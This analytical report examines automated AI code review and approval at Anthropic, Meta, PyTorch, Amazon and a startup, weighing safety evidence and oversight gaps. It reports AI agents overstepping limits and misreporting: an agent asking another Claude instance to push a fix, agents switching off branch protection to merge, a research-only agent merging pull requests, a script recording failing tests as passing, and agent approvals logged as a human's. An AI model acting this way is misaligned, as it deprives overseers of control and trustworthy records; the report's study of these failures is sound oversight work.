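Suppose engineers revert 0.2% of low-risk changes and 2% of high-risk ones, whoever approves them. If AI approves all the low-risk changes and people approve the rest, the revert rate for AI approvals will be a tenth of the rate for human approvals, even though AI is no better at reviewing. Even if AI approval doubled the revert rate for low-risk changes, AI would still appear five times safer than people. This is selection bias, because the policy gives AI the changes least likely to fail.

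Counting reverts also misses some harm. Rootly's engineers usually respond to a fault by turning off the feature flag, often without reverting any code. Vercel counts feature flags that are turned off as low-risk, and the code behind them can't cause an incident until someone turns them on.

Other companies' results have similar limits:

| Company | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled | Reverts steady at 0.8% | The period before automatic approval |
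| Rewind | No reverts or incidents linked to AI approvals after one week of live use | None reported |
| Microsoft's .NET team | 3 reverts among 535 agent-written changes | 33 among 4,251 other changes |

Microsoft says the difference it found is too small to be statistically meaningful. It also warns that engineers chose which tasks to give the agent, so the two groups of changes weren't alike. Wang says Assembled's results come from a rollout, not a randomized trial. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which reports on Meta's own automatic approvals, acknowledges the same limitation.

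### What a fair comparison would need

A company could have its AI review every low-risk change and also require a colleague's approval for a random half. It would follow both halves for the same length of time and count incidents, reverts and later repairs. Engineers could still ask for extra reviews, but the company would have to count each change in the group it was first assigned to. Otherwise, the changes engineers worried about would end up in the human-reviewed group, as they may have done at Vercel.

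The trial would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Vercel's repository would take about seven months to produce that many, even if every pull request were low-risk. Detecting a change in serious incidents would take longer because they are rarer.

None of the four companies ran such a trial, though Meta has shown that random assignment is practical. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 high-risk changes into two groups over five weeks. About half went through ordinary review. The rest also got an extra reviewer, and the author saw a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended up below Meta's high-risk threshold. Processing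 took only 0.45% longer.

These results suggest that the extra attention made authors more careful. But the trial measured Meta's own risk scores and reviewers' activity, not production incidents. It also added human review to risky changes instead of removing it from safe ones.

A smaller company could learn something from a less demanding test, in which engineers review a random sample of AI-approved changes before merging, without seeing the AI's verdict. The defects they found would show what human review still adds, which revert rates can't. The engineers would need enough time, since rushed reviewers who find nothing may just be rubber-stamping changes, the problem that led the company to use AI in the first place.

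## Automated approval at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta approve code automatically on a far larger scale than the companies in the previous section. By September 2026, Anthropic was merging more than 30,000 changes a day into its main codebase. Meta's system had reviewed over 535,000 changes when Meta described it in May. Both companies explain in detail how a change can merge without a human reviewer, but their safety figures don't isolate the effect of removing human review.

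### Anthropic's move from comments to approvals

In March 2026, Anthropic's review agents commented on nearly every pull request, and people made the approval decisions. Anthropic reported that a review took about 20 minutes and generally cost $15 to $25. The agents found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line edit that would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

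Anthropic didn't report how many defects the agents missed.

By August, Anthropic let agents review and merge some code themselves. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, said Claude wrote about 80% of merged code and that Anthropic reserved human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases still had strict human approval. Anthropic had already let teams approve the security of their own project plans if Claude rated the launch low-risk.

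The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, published a fuller account in October. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), a classifier determines whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code.

The volume of code helps explain the change. In Anthropic's monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take more than 300 people a full workday. Claude Code has a separate repository, so its classifier might not decide who approves these changes.

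### The layers of review

A typical Claude Code change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, the build and a style checker. A second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. Once the pull request is open, required checks test the code on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the review ranks the survivors by severity.
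4. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. The classifier sets the number of people who must approve.
6. A merge queue runs the checks again.
7. After the merge, a feature flag limits the change to Anthropic's employees at first. The team then releases it gradually, while the author and the engineer on call watch for problems.

Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. According to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), these files include billing code, the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers, and the files that configure automated checks. Including the updater makes sense because a fault in it could stop users from receiving the fix.

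Anthropic is more cautious in its advice to customers. Its course *AI in the PR review loop* says they need branch protection that requires a code owner's approval. A company that copies the Claude Code team's lowest tier therefore goes further than the course recommends.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, "who can be the author". It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. Reverts and incidents must not rise, since repairs would then take up the time saved on review. This goal makes sense for honest mistakes, but it protects against a dishonest author only if someone else controls the reviewing agents.

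### Checking the AI reviewers

Anthropic logs every automatic approval with the information and reasoning behind it. The logs go to a security monitoring system, which raises alerts if agents behave unexpectedly. People also review a sample of the approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton doesn't give the sample's size, but even a small one would be a lot of work. If half of the monorepo's 30,000 daily changes were approved automatically, a 1% sample would be 150 changes a day.

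New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", posting comments for people to approve until they have earned trust. Security staff also try to get malicious changes past them. This is a harder test than agreement with human reviewers because the testers know which changes are bad, but Clinton doesn't report how many the agents caught.

Clinton reports that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That figure may be too high, because the review agents can look up past incidents and Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic removed that information for the test.

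The Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test for its reviewer. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score on these tests. The team can therefore assess a new model before relying on it, but the tests don't include types of failure that haven't happened yet.

Clinton also says that agents with narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots". This claim is doubtful if the agents run on the same model, for the reasons given in the section on experiments.

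### An agent asks another agent to push a fix

When an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes a report and sometimes a fix. It has permission to create documents, post in company channels and read the logs, but not to deploy anything.

The incident in the first section happened after a model upgrade. This agent asked another instance of Claude, which could write code, to push a fix, and a human review gate caught the attempt.

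The first agent's permission to post messages let it reach other agents that could do things it couldn't, even though its own permissions had seemed safe. Clinton concluded that boundaries should be set around access and actions, not around a model's instructions or what people believe it can do. Anthropic still lets agents talk to each other, and they now do so routinely on Slack.

This story often reassures people who want to keep human approval, and it should, because the gate worked only because a person had to approve the change. In a repository where low-risk changes can merge without human approval, a small fix might have merged without any gate. A company that allows this needs to know which agents can submit such changes, including at another agent's request.

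### Fewer reverts per change

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if merged pull requests rose from 1,000 to 2,000 and the share reverted fell from 5% to 3%, reverts would rise from 50 to 60.

The figures compare two periods, not similar changes under different approval rules, so the lower rate could have many causes. The team moved most of the reading to machines and invested in making mistakes easier to undo. The models writing the code may have improved, or agents may have split their work into smaller pull requests, each less likely to need reverting. The team can also turn off a faulty feature with its flag, which wouldn't count as a revert.

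Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that this process works. It sells the reviewer, and in November it launched Claude Ship, which Smith (2026) presents in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* as an attempt to reduce delays in code review.

### Practitioners' objections

The developer paddo admires most of the Claude Code team's process but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, the agents that vote on a suspected bug may all share it. paddo runs a similar process that adds a review by a model from another AI developer, and counted what those reviews found over about five weeks.

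In 51 cases, the other model reviewed a change after Claude had. It found at least one real bug in 45 of those cases and a serious one in 29. One change counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

These counts probably overstate what Claude missed. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found one were of the same pull request. Claude also decided which findings held up. Most importantly, paddo didn't compare the other models with a second Claude review of the same changes, which might have found some of the same bugs. The log is a good reason to try a second model, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model rather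 than from reviewing the code again.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The same was probably true of many large programs before AI. Parts of the code that nobody understood would be more worrying, because someone still has to repair them when they fail.

The team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. The rule is straightforward when an engineer merges the change, but an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all code at Anthropic. Clinton says that engineers own the final approval, but an agent can't be held responsible for an outage, so the company needs to know which engineer is responsible for each change the agent merges.

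According to InfoQ, the team disclosed that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, according to paddo. The team also says it still lacks a control, which InfoQ's summary doesn't name.

### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

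Meta had a similar shortage of reviewers. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). "Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change.

Most changes must pass three layers of checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code that requires additional reviews and code within the scope of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from automated approval. Meta therefore doesn't need to persuade its financial auditor that RADAR's approval is enough.

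Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in production. Meta expresses the limit on this risk as a percentile, so a limit of P20, for example, means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can continue.

Finally, a language model checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors or security flaws. It can approve the change only if every edit is of a safe kind and it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. A self-rating of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of such approvals are correct.

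The limits depend on where the change comes from:

| Source of the change | Does AI review each change? | Usual risk limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes edits by fixed rules | No | None | Meta has approved the program |
| AI-generated bulk edits | Yes | P20 | Meta has vetted the setup |
| Meta's coding agent, RACER | Yes | P20, or P50 for trusted tasks | A clean recent record and a daily cap |
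| Person | Yes | P5 | An eligible author and no blocked files |

Individual organizations within Meta can choose different limits. One organization effectively bypasses the risk score for bots' changes and relies on the language model's review instead.

RACER works from "runbooks", each a stored set of instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can merge automatically only after the runbook has a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Even then, Meta caps how many of its changes can merge each day, at up to 2,000 for runbooks with a good record. Meta also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names from automatic merging, so that they can't alter the testing system unsupervised. After RADAR approves a bot's change, a delay gives people time to reject it.

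RADAR can let an engineer's change merge immediately and postpone human review. A stricter check can then waive that review. The engineer must belong to an on-call rotation, so anyone who skips review may have to deal with the consequences.

Meta sets a stricter limit for people than for bots. A runbook repeats the same kind of task, so its record helps predict how its next change will go, while an engineer's next change could be of any kind. The stricter limit can also cover changes that engineers write with AI, because these can count as human-authored.

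### What RADAR's record shows

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

Much of that difference must come from which changes RADAR selects. To illustrate the risk score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, the other 90% would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's usual limits are much stricter than this 90% cutoff, and its other checks remove more risky changes.

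The reported rates may also be too low because Adams and colleagues calculate them from all the changes RADAR reviewed, not only those it merged. Some of the other 203,570 changes may never have merged, and unmerged changes can't be reverted. If none of them merged, the revert rate for RADAR's merged changes would be about half the rate for other changes, not a third.

The totals also don't show how safe agents' changes were. RADAR reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day, while RACER was merging only about 3,000 a week, so most of the changes reviewed at the peak must have come from other sources. If many came from programs that follow fixed rules, RADAR's record reflects the safety of those programs' changes more than the safety of agents' changes.

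Meta also relaxed the risk limit from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety. But they report RADAR's approval rate, 60.31%, only for the period after the change. They also combine the reverts and incidents from before and after the change, which could hide a later increase in incidents.

A footnote contains more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident, and Adams and colleagues appear to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, human review would have done little to prevent these incidents, although it might have prevented smaller faults. Adams and colleagues, who all work at Meta, don't explain how the experts reached this judgement.

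Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes with human review took over 330% longer. They also report that time spent in review and waiting for it was 35% lower.

Meta is well placed to run the trial outlined in the previous section, which needs about 5,800 changes in each group. At its peak, RADAR would approve about 15,000 changes a day, so Meta could fill both groups in a day, then wait to see which changes it had to revert. Incidents are rarer than reverts. If the normal rate were one in 10,000 changes, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 changes in each group, or about a month at that pace. People would have to review half of those changes.

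### GreenLight and OpenAI's practice

In May 2026, the PyTorch project, which develops an open-source library for building AI models, announced a plan for an open-source version of RADAR (PyTorch, 2026). By November, a tool called GreenLight was letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests submitted by PyTorch's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

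The May plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned. PyTorch said it wanted to make easy reviews faster without lowering its standards. At the time, it expected people to read every line of AI-written code they submitted, and it didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. If those rules still apply, the maintainer who submits a change is still its first reader, and GreenLight replaces the second reader.

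Relying on trusted authors should keep out careless work by newcomers, but it gives much less protection if someone steals a maintainer's account, as happened with the axios library. That risk matters for a project that many others build on. RADAR itself excludes open-source code, and PyTorch offered little evidence for extending the approach, saying only that staff had used RADAR at Meta and that its approvals "are good".

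According to InfoQ, OpenAI also describes ways to automate approval while still having people review risky changes. Lopopolo's first-hand account, described earlier, covers one internal product whose agents often merged their own work. In September 2026, Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) relayed a report from The New Stack that OpenAI was also using AI to block changes. Letting an AI block code is a smaller step than letting it approve code, because an engineer whose change is wrongly blocked will notice and can ask a person to look, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed.

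## An audit of agent-submitted approvals at one startup

Between 3 October and mid-October 2026, Bashi AI, a financial-technology startup, merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting a bot's dependency updates. Each change had an approval from an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's GitHub account, and GitHub recorded that approval as the lead's own.

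Adam Manji, the lead at one startup, wrote *Who Approved This?* about twelve weeks of work with two engineers. The three merged 786 pull requests, and Manji links 657 of them to agents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, so it needed evidence of controlled changes for criterion CC8.1. Unlike researchers who rely on public logs, Manji also had transcripts of agent sessions. If a transcript contained the command behind an approval or merge, Manji could tell that an agent had issued it.

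### Testing the revision that merged

A revision is a fixed snapshot of the code, and every new commit creates another. For each merge, Manji checked whether a non-author account had approved the exact revision that merged, and whether the required check had passed on that revision. Both had to happen before the merge, and approval of an earlier revision didn't count.

A merge on 14 October shows how the test works. Agents had split a visual redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and only the bottom one led directly into main. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then folded the upper seven into the bottom one, which gave it a new revision with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. The test goes as follows, with times in UTC:

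1. The revision that entered main was the combined one, so the engineer's earlier approval doesn't count. GitHub had already dismissed it.
2. The engineer approved the combined revision at 17:51:59.
3. The required check started on that revision at 18:06:05 and passed at 18:06:30.
4. The merge followed at 18:06:44, so this change passes the test.

The engineer had at most 34 minutes with the combined change before approving it. The record doesn't show how much of that time the engineer spent reading it.

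### Results before and after enforcement

Manji ran the test on every merge except 63 dependency updates by a bot:

| Period | Merges | Approval on the merged revision | Check passed on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
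| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During setup, the team tested nearly everything but often skipped approval. No one but the author had approved 264 of the changes before they merged, and another 22 had approvals only for earlier revisions. The company's control took effect later, so these merges didn't breach it.

GitHub was blocking any merge to main that lacked an approval or a passing check, so the perfect score there mostly shows that nobody had turned the block off. That is still useful to know, because agents had turned it off repeatedly in the previous two weeks.

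### What the 71 approvals can and can't show

From 28 September, agent sessions submitted all 88 approvals that Manji's account gave on the engineers' pull requests. Of these pull requests, 71 were merged with no other approval, and the changes in 57 of those also showed signs of an agent's work. For those 57, GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work, although an agent had built the change and another session had approved it.

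It is unclear how many of the 71 changes merged without a human decision. Manji sometimes decided to accept a change and had a session submit the approval. At other times, Manji told a session to review the change as an adversary and left the decision to it. Manji kept no record of which approvals were which, and most went through the same tool, which confirmed that the tests had passed and then approved the change. The number without a human decision could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 71, although either extreme is unlikely because Manji said both kinds of approval occurred.

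The other 192 approvals came from the engineers' accounts, but they aren't a reliable count of human decisions. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using review agents, so agents may have submitted more than the 71 approvals Manji could trace to them.

Even the approvals that Manji delegated may have provided some separation of duties. An engineer had submitted the change and Manji controlled the reviewing agent, so the engineer didn't control both submission and approval. But Manji's account could also merge changes and switch off the approval rule, so any agent using it could do the same. An auditor could not have known that an agent was involved.

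By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look. Manji proposes telling the auditor that agents submitted these approvals and recording who is responsible for each decision. No such record exists for the 71 changes, and nobody can reconstruct one now.

### How changes got around the rule

On 25 September, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed it. That session and the agents working under it used administrator rights to merge nine pull requests, then restored the rule.

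During the transition, a script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, under a recorded emergency procedure, scripts lifted the approval rule for administrators during individual merges. The team later approved all but four of these changes. Manji notes that an auditor would treat late approval under an emergency procedure differently from no approval.

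Anyone who checked the settings between these merges would have found the rule on. SLSA addresses this by requiring continuity, so if a change enters a protected branch while a control is off, the organization can claim that control only from a later revision. By that standard, Bashi AI could claim the rule for its main branch no earlier than the end of these suspensions.

On 1 October, the merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they hadn't. It had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. Enforcement was off, so the script was the only remaining safeguard. Three of the changes had failed the test, and no test run had started on the fourth before it was merged. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so these changes may not have caused the failure.

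On 14 October, before the combined redesign reached main, the agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. The rule was never meant to cover those branches. Six of the merges relied on approvals of older revisions, and their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. All six passed, and the combined change still had to satisfy the rule on main. This is a reasonable way to assemble a large change, but GitHub's history lists all seven merges under Manji's name, even though an agent planned and carried them out.

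### Instructions without a mechanism

On 19 August, an agent that was supposed only to research and report back merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. Manji found out through a routine query, not from the agent's report.

Manji turned corrections like this into standing rules in files for later sessions to read. Of the 45 rules written between 21 September and 8 October, 3 had an enforcement mechanism and 7 had a partial one. The other 35 were only text, available to a session only if it received the file. A model helped classify the rules, and no second person checked the classification.

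*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and almost never followed others. A team that writes a new correction can't assume agents will follow it consistently. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats such files as context, and that blocking an action regardless of the model's decision takes a separate mechanism.

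Bashi AI couldn't have turned all 35 rules into simple settings. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, looked for security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of those rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match Yan required. Software can block a particular command, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires judging what counts as a secret. The instruction that the research agent ignored would have been easier to enforce, because a login that can read code but not merge it would have stopped the agent.

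### What the engineers said they read

Manji asked the two engineers, E1 and E2, to rate from 1 to 5 how far they had read and understood every changed line. E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

E1's review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings against real data or other evidence and decides whether to approve. This puts a person's judgement behind the approval, but E1 could still miss a defect that the agents didn't mention. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in GitHub's log.

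Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code itself. E1 found a test that had passed in the automated run but failed in three of five runs on E1's computer. E2 cited boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what a program should accept.

E1 found less value in repeating approvals. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed after review. In 29 cases, the change only brought the pull request up to date with main. E1 said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when the proposed edits were the same. A rule that protects against late edits can therefore lead to approvals with almost no review.

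On 16 October, just after the study period, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. E1 could have prevented this by requesting changes until the figure was fixed.

The two people who gave these answers were talking to their manager, so they may have softened their criticism. Their answers help explain what an approval meant on this team but provide little evidence of how engineers elsewhere review code.

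### How much one team's records can prove

The enforced period lasted only two weeks, and the 27% share of merges that relied on agent-submitted approvals depends heavily on how one technical lead chose to work, so it isn't an estimate for other startups. The finding that GitHub can record an agent's approval as a person's is much stronger, because one well-documented case is enough to show this.

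Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The findings are unflattering to Manji, but Manji may not have noticed or recorded other incidents. The explanations of what went wrong rely partly on a change log that agents helped write, and that log had listed the four untested or failing changes as passing. The merge test results are more reliable because they come from GitHub's own records. Manji suggests that having one of the engineers rerun the test would be a stronger check. Outsiders can't rerun it because the company is keeping the underlying data private.

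The study also can't show whether the approval rule made the code safer, because Manji didn't compare defects before and after. Merges rose from about 45 to 129 a week once the rule applied to everyone, and the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours. But the team also changed its tests and merging process in the same weeks and cleared a large backlog.

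### Proposed remedies

Manji lists eight remedies, most of which Bashi AI had not tried:

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Give agents their own accounts, require approval from a human code owner and let only people change protection settings | Untested |
| Require someone other than the last person to push code to approve that push | Untested |
| Name the agent session in every review and merge message | Untested |
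| Decide which branches the rule covers, and protect working branches if their merges must count as evidence | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required check on the exact revision | In place |
| Run the merge test on a schedule and report results for each branch | Run once, for the study |
| Log every change to protection settings and the reason for it, and keep a history of what the required check tests | Untested |
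| Ask reviewers regularly what they read and what they rely on | Untested as a routine |

The first remedy matters most for the 71 approvals. It includes a human code owner because separate accounts alone wouldn't be enough. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews.

Naming the session, or noting that Manji had agreed to a change, is weaker evidence because an agent could write either one itself. Manji argues that evidence of a person's decision has to come through a channel that the agent can't use.

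Submitting approvals personally wouldn't take Manji long, since the 88 approvals on engineers' work came to about five a day. Reading the changes properly would take much longer, and the remedies don't require it. Manji recommends that a team state what its approvals mean. At Bashi AI, by E1's account, an approval means a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they read every line.

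Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account, and the working branches were still unprotected. Manji planned to adopt the first four remedies before the auditor tested the company's controls.

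## Employer mandates to use AI, and the review rules that came with them

At Bashi AI, the technical lead decided how much work to give agents. Engineers at large companies often have less say, because their employers set targets for AI use or ask about it in performance reviews. Evidence on these mandates comes mostly from leaked memos, anonymous employees and the companies' replies. These accounts often conflict, most of all at Amazon.

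### Amazon's target for AI use

Amazon released its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In a memo that November, it steered engineers towards Kiro and said it did not plan to support more AI coding tools from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that staff kept asking for Claude, and that Amazon eventually gave them access to it and to OpenAI's Codex.

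Amazon's leaders also set a weekly 80% target for AI use, but reports differ on which tools it covers. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes it as a goal for using Kiro. Tilo's (2026) *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* describes a target for more than 80% of developers to use any kind of AI each week. Both versions track whether engineers use a tool, without tracking whether anyone checks the result.

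### The December 2025 disruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage of a service that helps customers track their spending. The outage affected part of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's summary of the report.

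Amazon blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role caused the disruption and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

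These accounts are compatible, because a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but might not have done so.

Amazon agrees that it tightened its controls afterwards, and says they now include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague reviews each action on a live system, or only the decision to give someone access. Either way, the control addresses a risk that pull request approval can't, because an agent with direct access to a live system can change it without opening a pull request.

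A second incident is also in dispute. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but also said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident was confined to an internal system, but what happened remains unclear.

### The March outages and the reported sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

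Amazon's retail technology group discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Citing the note, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. It attributed this requirement to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge.

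The Financial Times paraphrased the rule, so readers can't tell whether the note announced a new requirement, proposed one or described what some teams already did. Rogelberg reported that Amazon would introduce the rule through the meeting, while The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described it as already in force.

Amazon denied this to Fortune and later published a statement calling reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The statement also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon rejects the idea that senior staff must sign off on *every* AI-assisted change. That wording, which may be the magazine's, would still allow required sign-off on some changes.

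Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user's mistake spread further than it should have. The weak safeguard may well have mattered more, but the AI's advice still contributed to the incident.

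A rule limited to AI-written code wouldn't have covered that change. A rule requiring senior sign-off on anything AI-assisted might have covered it, if the engineer had said they had taken advice from an AI tool. The senior engineer would still have had to notice the error or know that the wiki was out of date.

Amazon's denial also covers only outages within one week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. Roytburg relays the newspaper's report that an early version of a meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference disappeared before the meeting. Someone may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and comparing the two versions can't show which.

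Both sides agree that an AI tool played some part in one March incident, but they disagree about the sign-off rule. Amazon's statement doesn't settle whether AI-assisted changes had caused problems over the longer period.

### Two reviews for critical systems

NDTV, citing Business Insider, later reported that Amazon had announced a different rule for 335 systems that directly affect customers' shopping. During a 90-day "code safety reset," engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. CNBC had also reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site.

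As described, the two-review rule depends on which system a change affects, not on the author's seniority or use of AI. This may explain part of the dispute, because Amazon could have adopted the rule while truthfully denying that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

### Shopify, Meta and Microsoft

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had one of the earliest and most explicit mandates. In a March 2025 memo to staff, chief executive Tobi Lütke called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work (Fortune, 2025). Lütke also wrote that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews (Willison, 2025).

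People still reviewed all production code at Shopify, and the reviewers' capacity had become the constraint, according to Bessemer Venture Partners (2026), an early investor in the company. Shopify also expected engineers to understand the systems two or three layers below their own work. It set no hard limit on AI spending, although one person could run up a five-figure bill in a week.

By September 2026, Lütke, who had made AI use an expectation at Shopify, was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then had to review or fix (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*).

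Shopify might spread review work more widely by having its internal coding agent, River, work only in public Slack channels, where anyone in the company can help. Willison (2026) quotes Lütke, the chief executive, as saying that more than 100 people take part in his channel. Other employees' channels probably attract fewer helpers.

The best-known pressure to use AI at Meta came from an employee's project rather than a formal mandate. The project, an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they used. Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. This figure is a poor measure of how much code people had to review, because agents reread the same files many times.

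The leaderboard came down after press coverage, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended the idea behind it. He said that Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. The claim leaves out how productivity was measured and who reviewed the additional code. Meta responded to the shortage of reviewers with RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically.

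Microsoft asked some managers to consider the use of internal AI tools when evaluating employees, according to Fortune (2025). Ring, Amazon's home-security business, encouraged staff to use AI at least once a day.

### When people work for the score

Employers have a reasonable case for setting targets. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. But Luria also warned that people will use a resource more if they expect to be rewarded for it.

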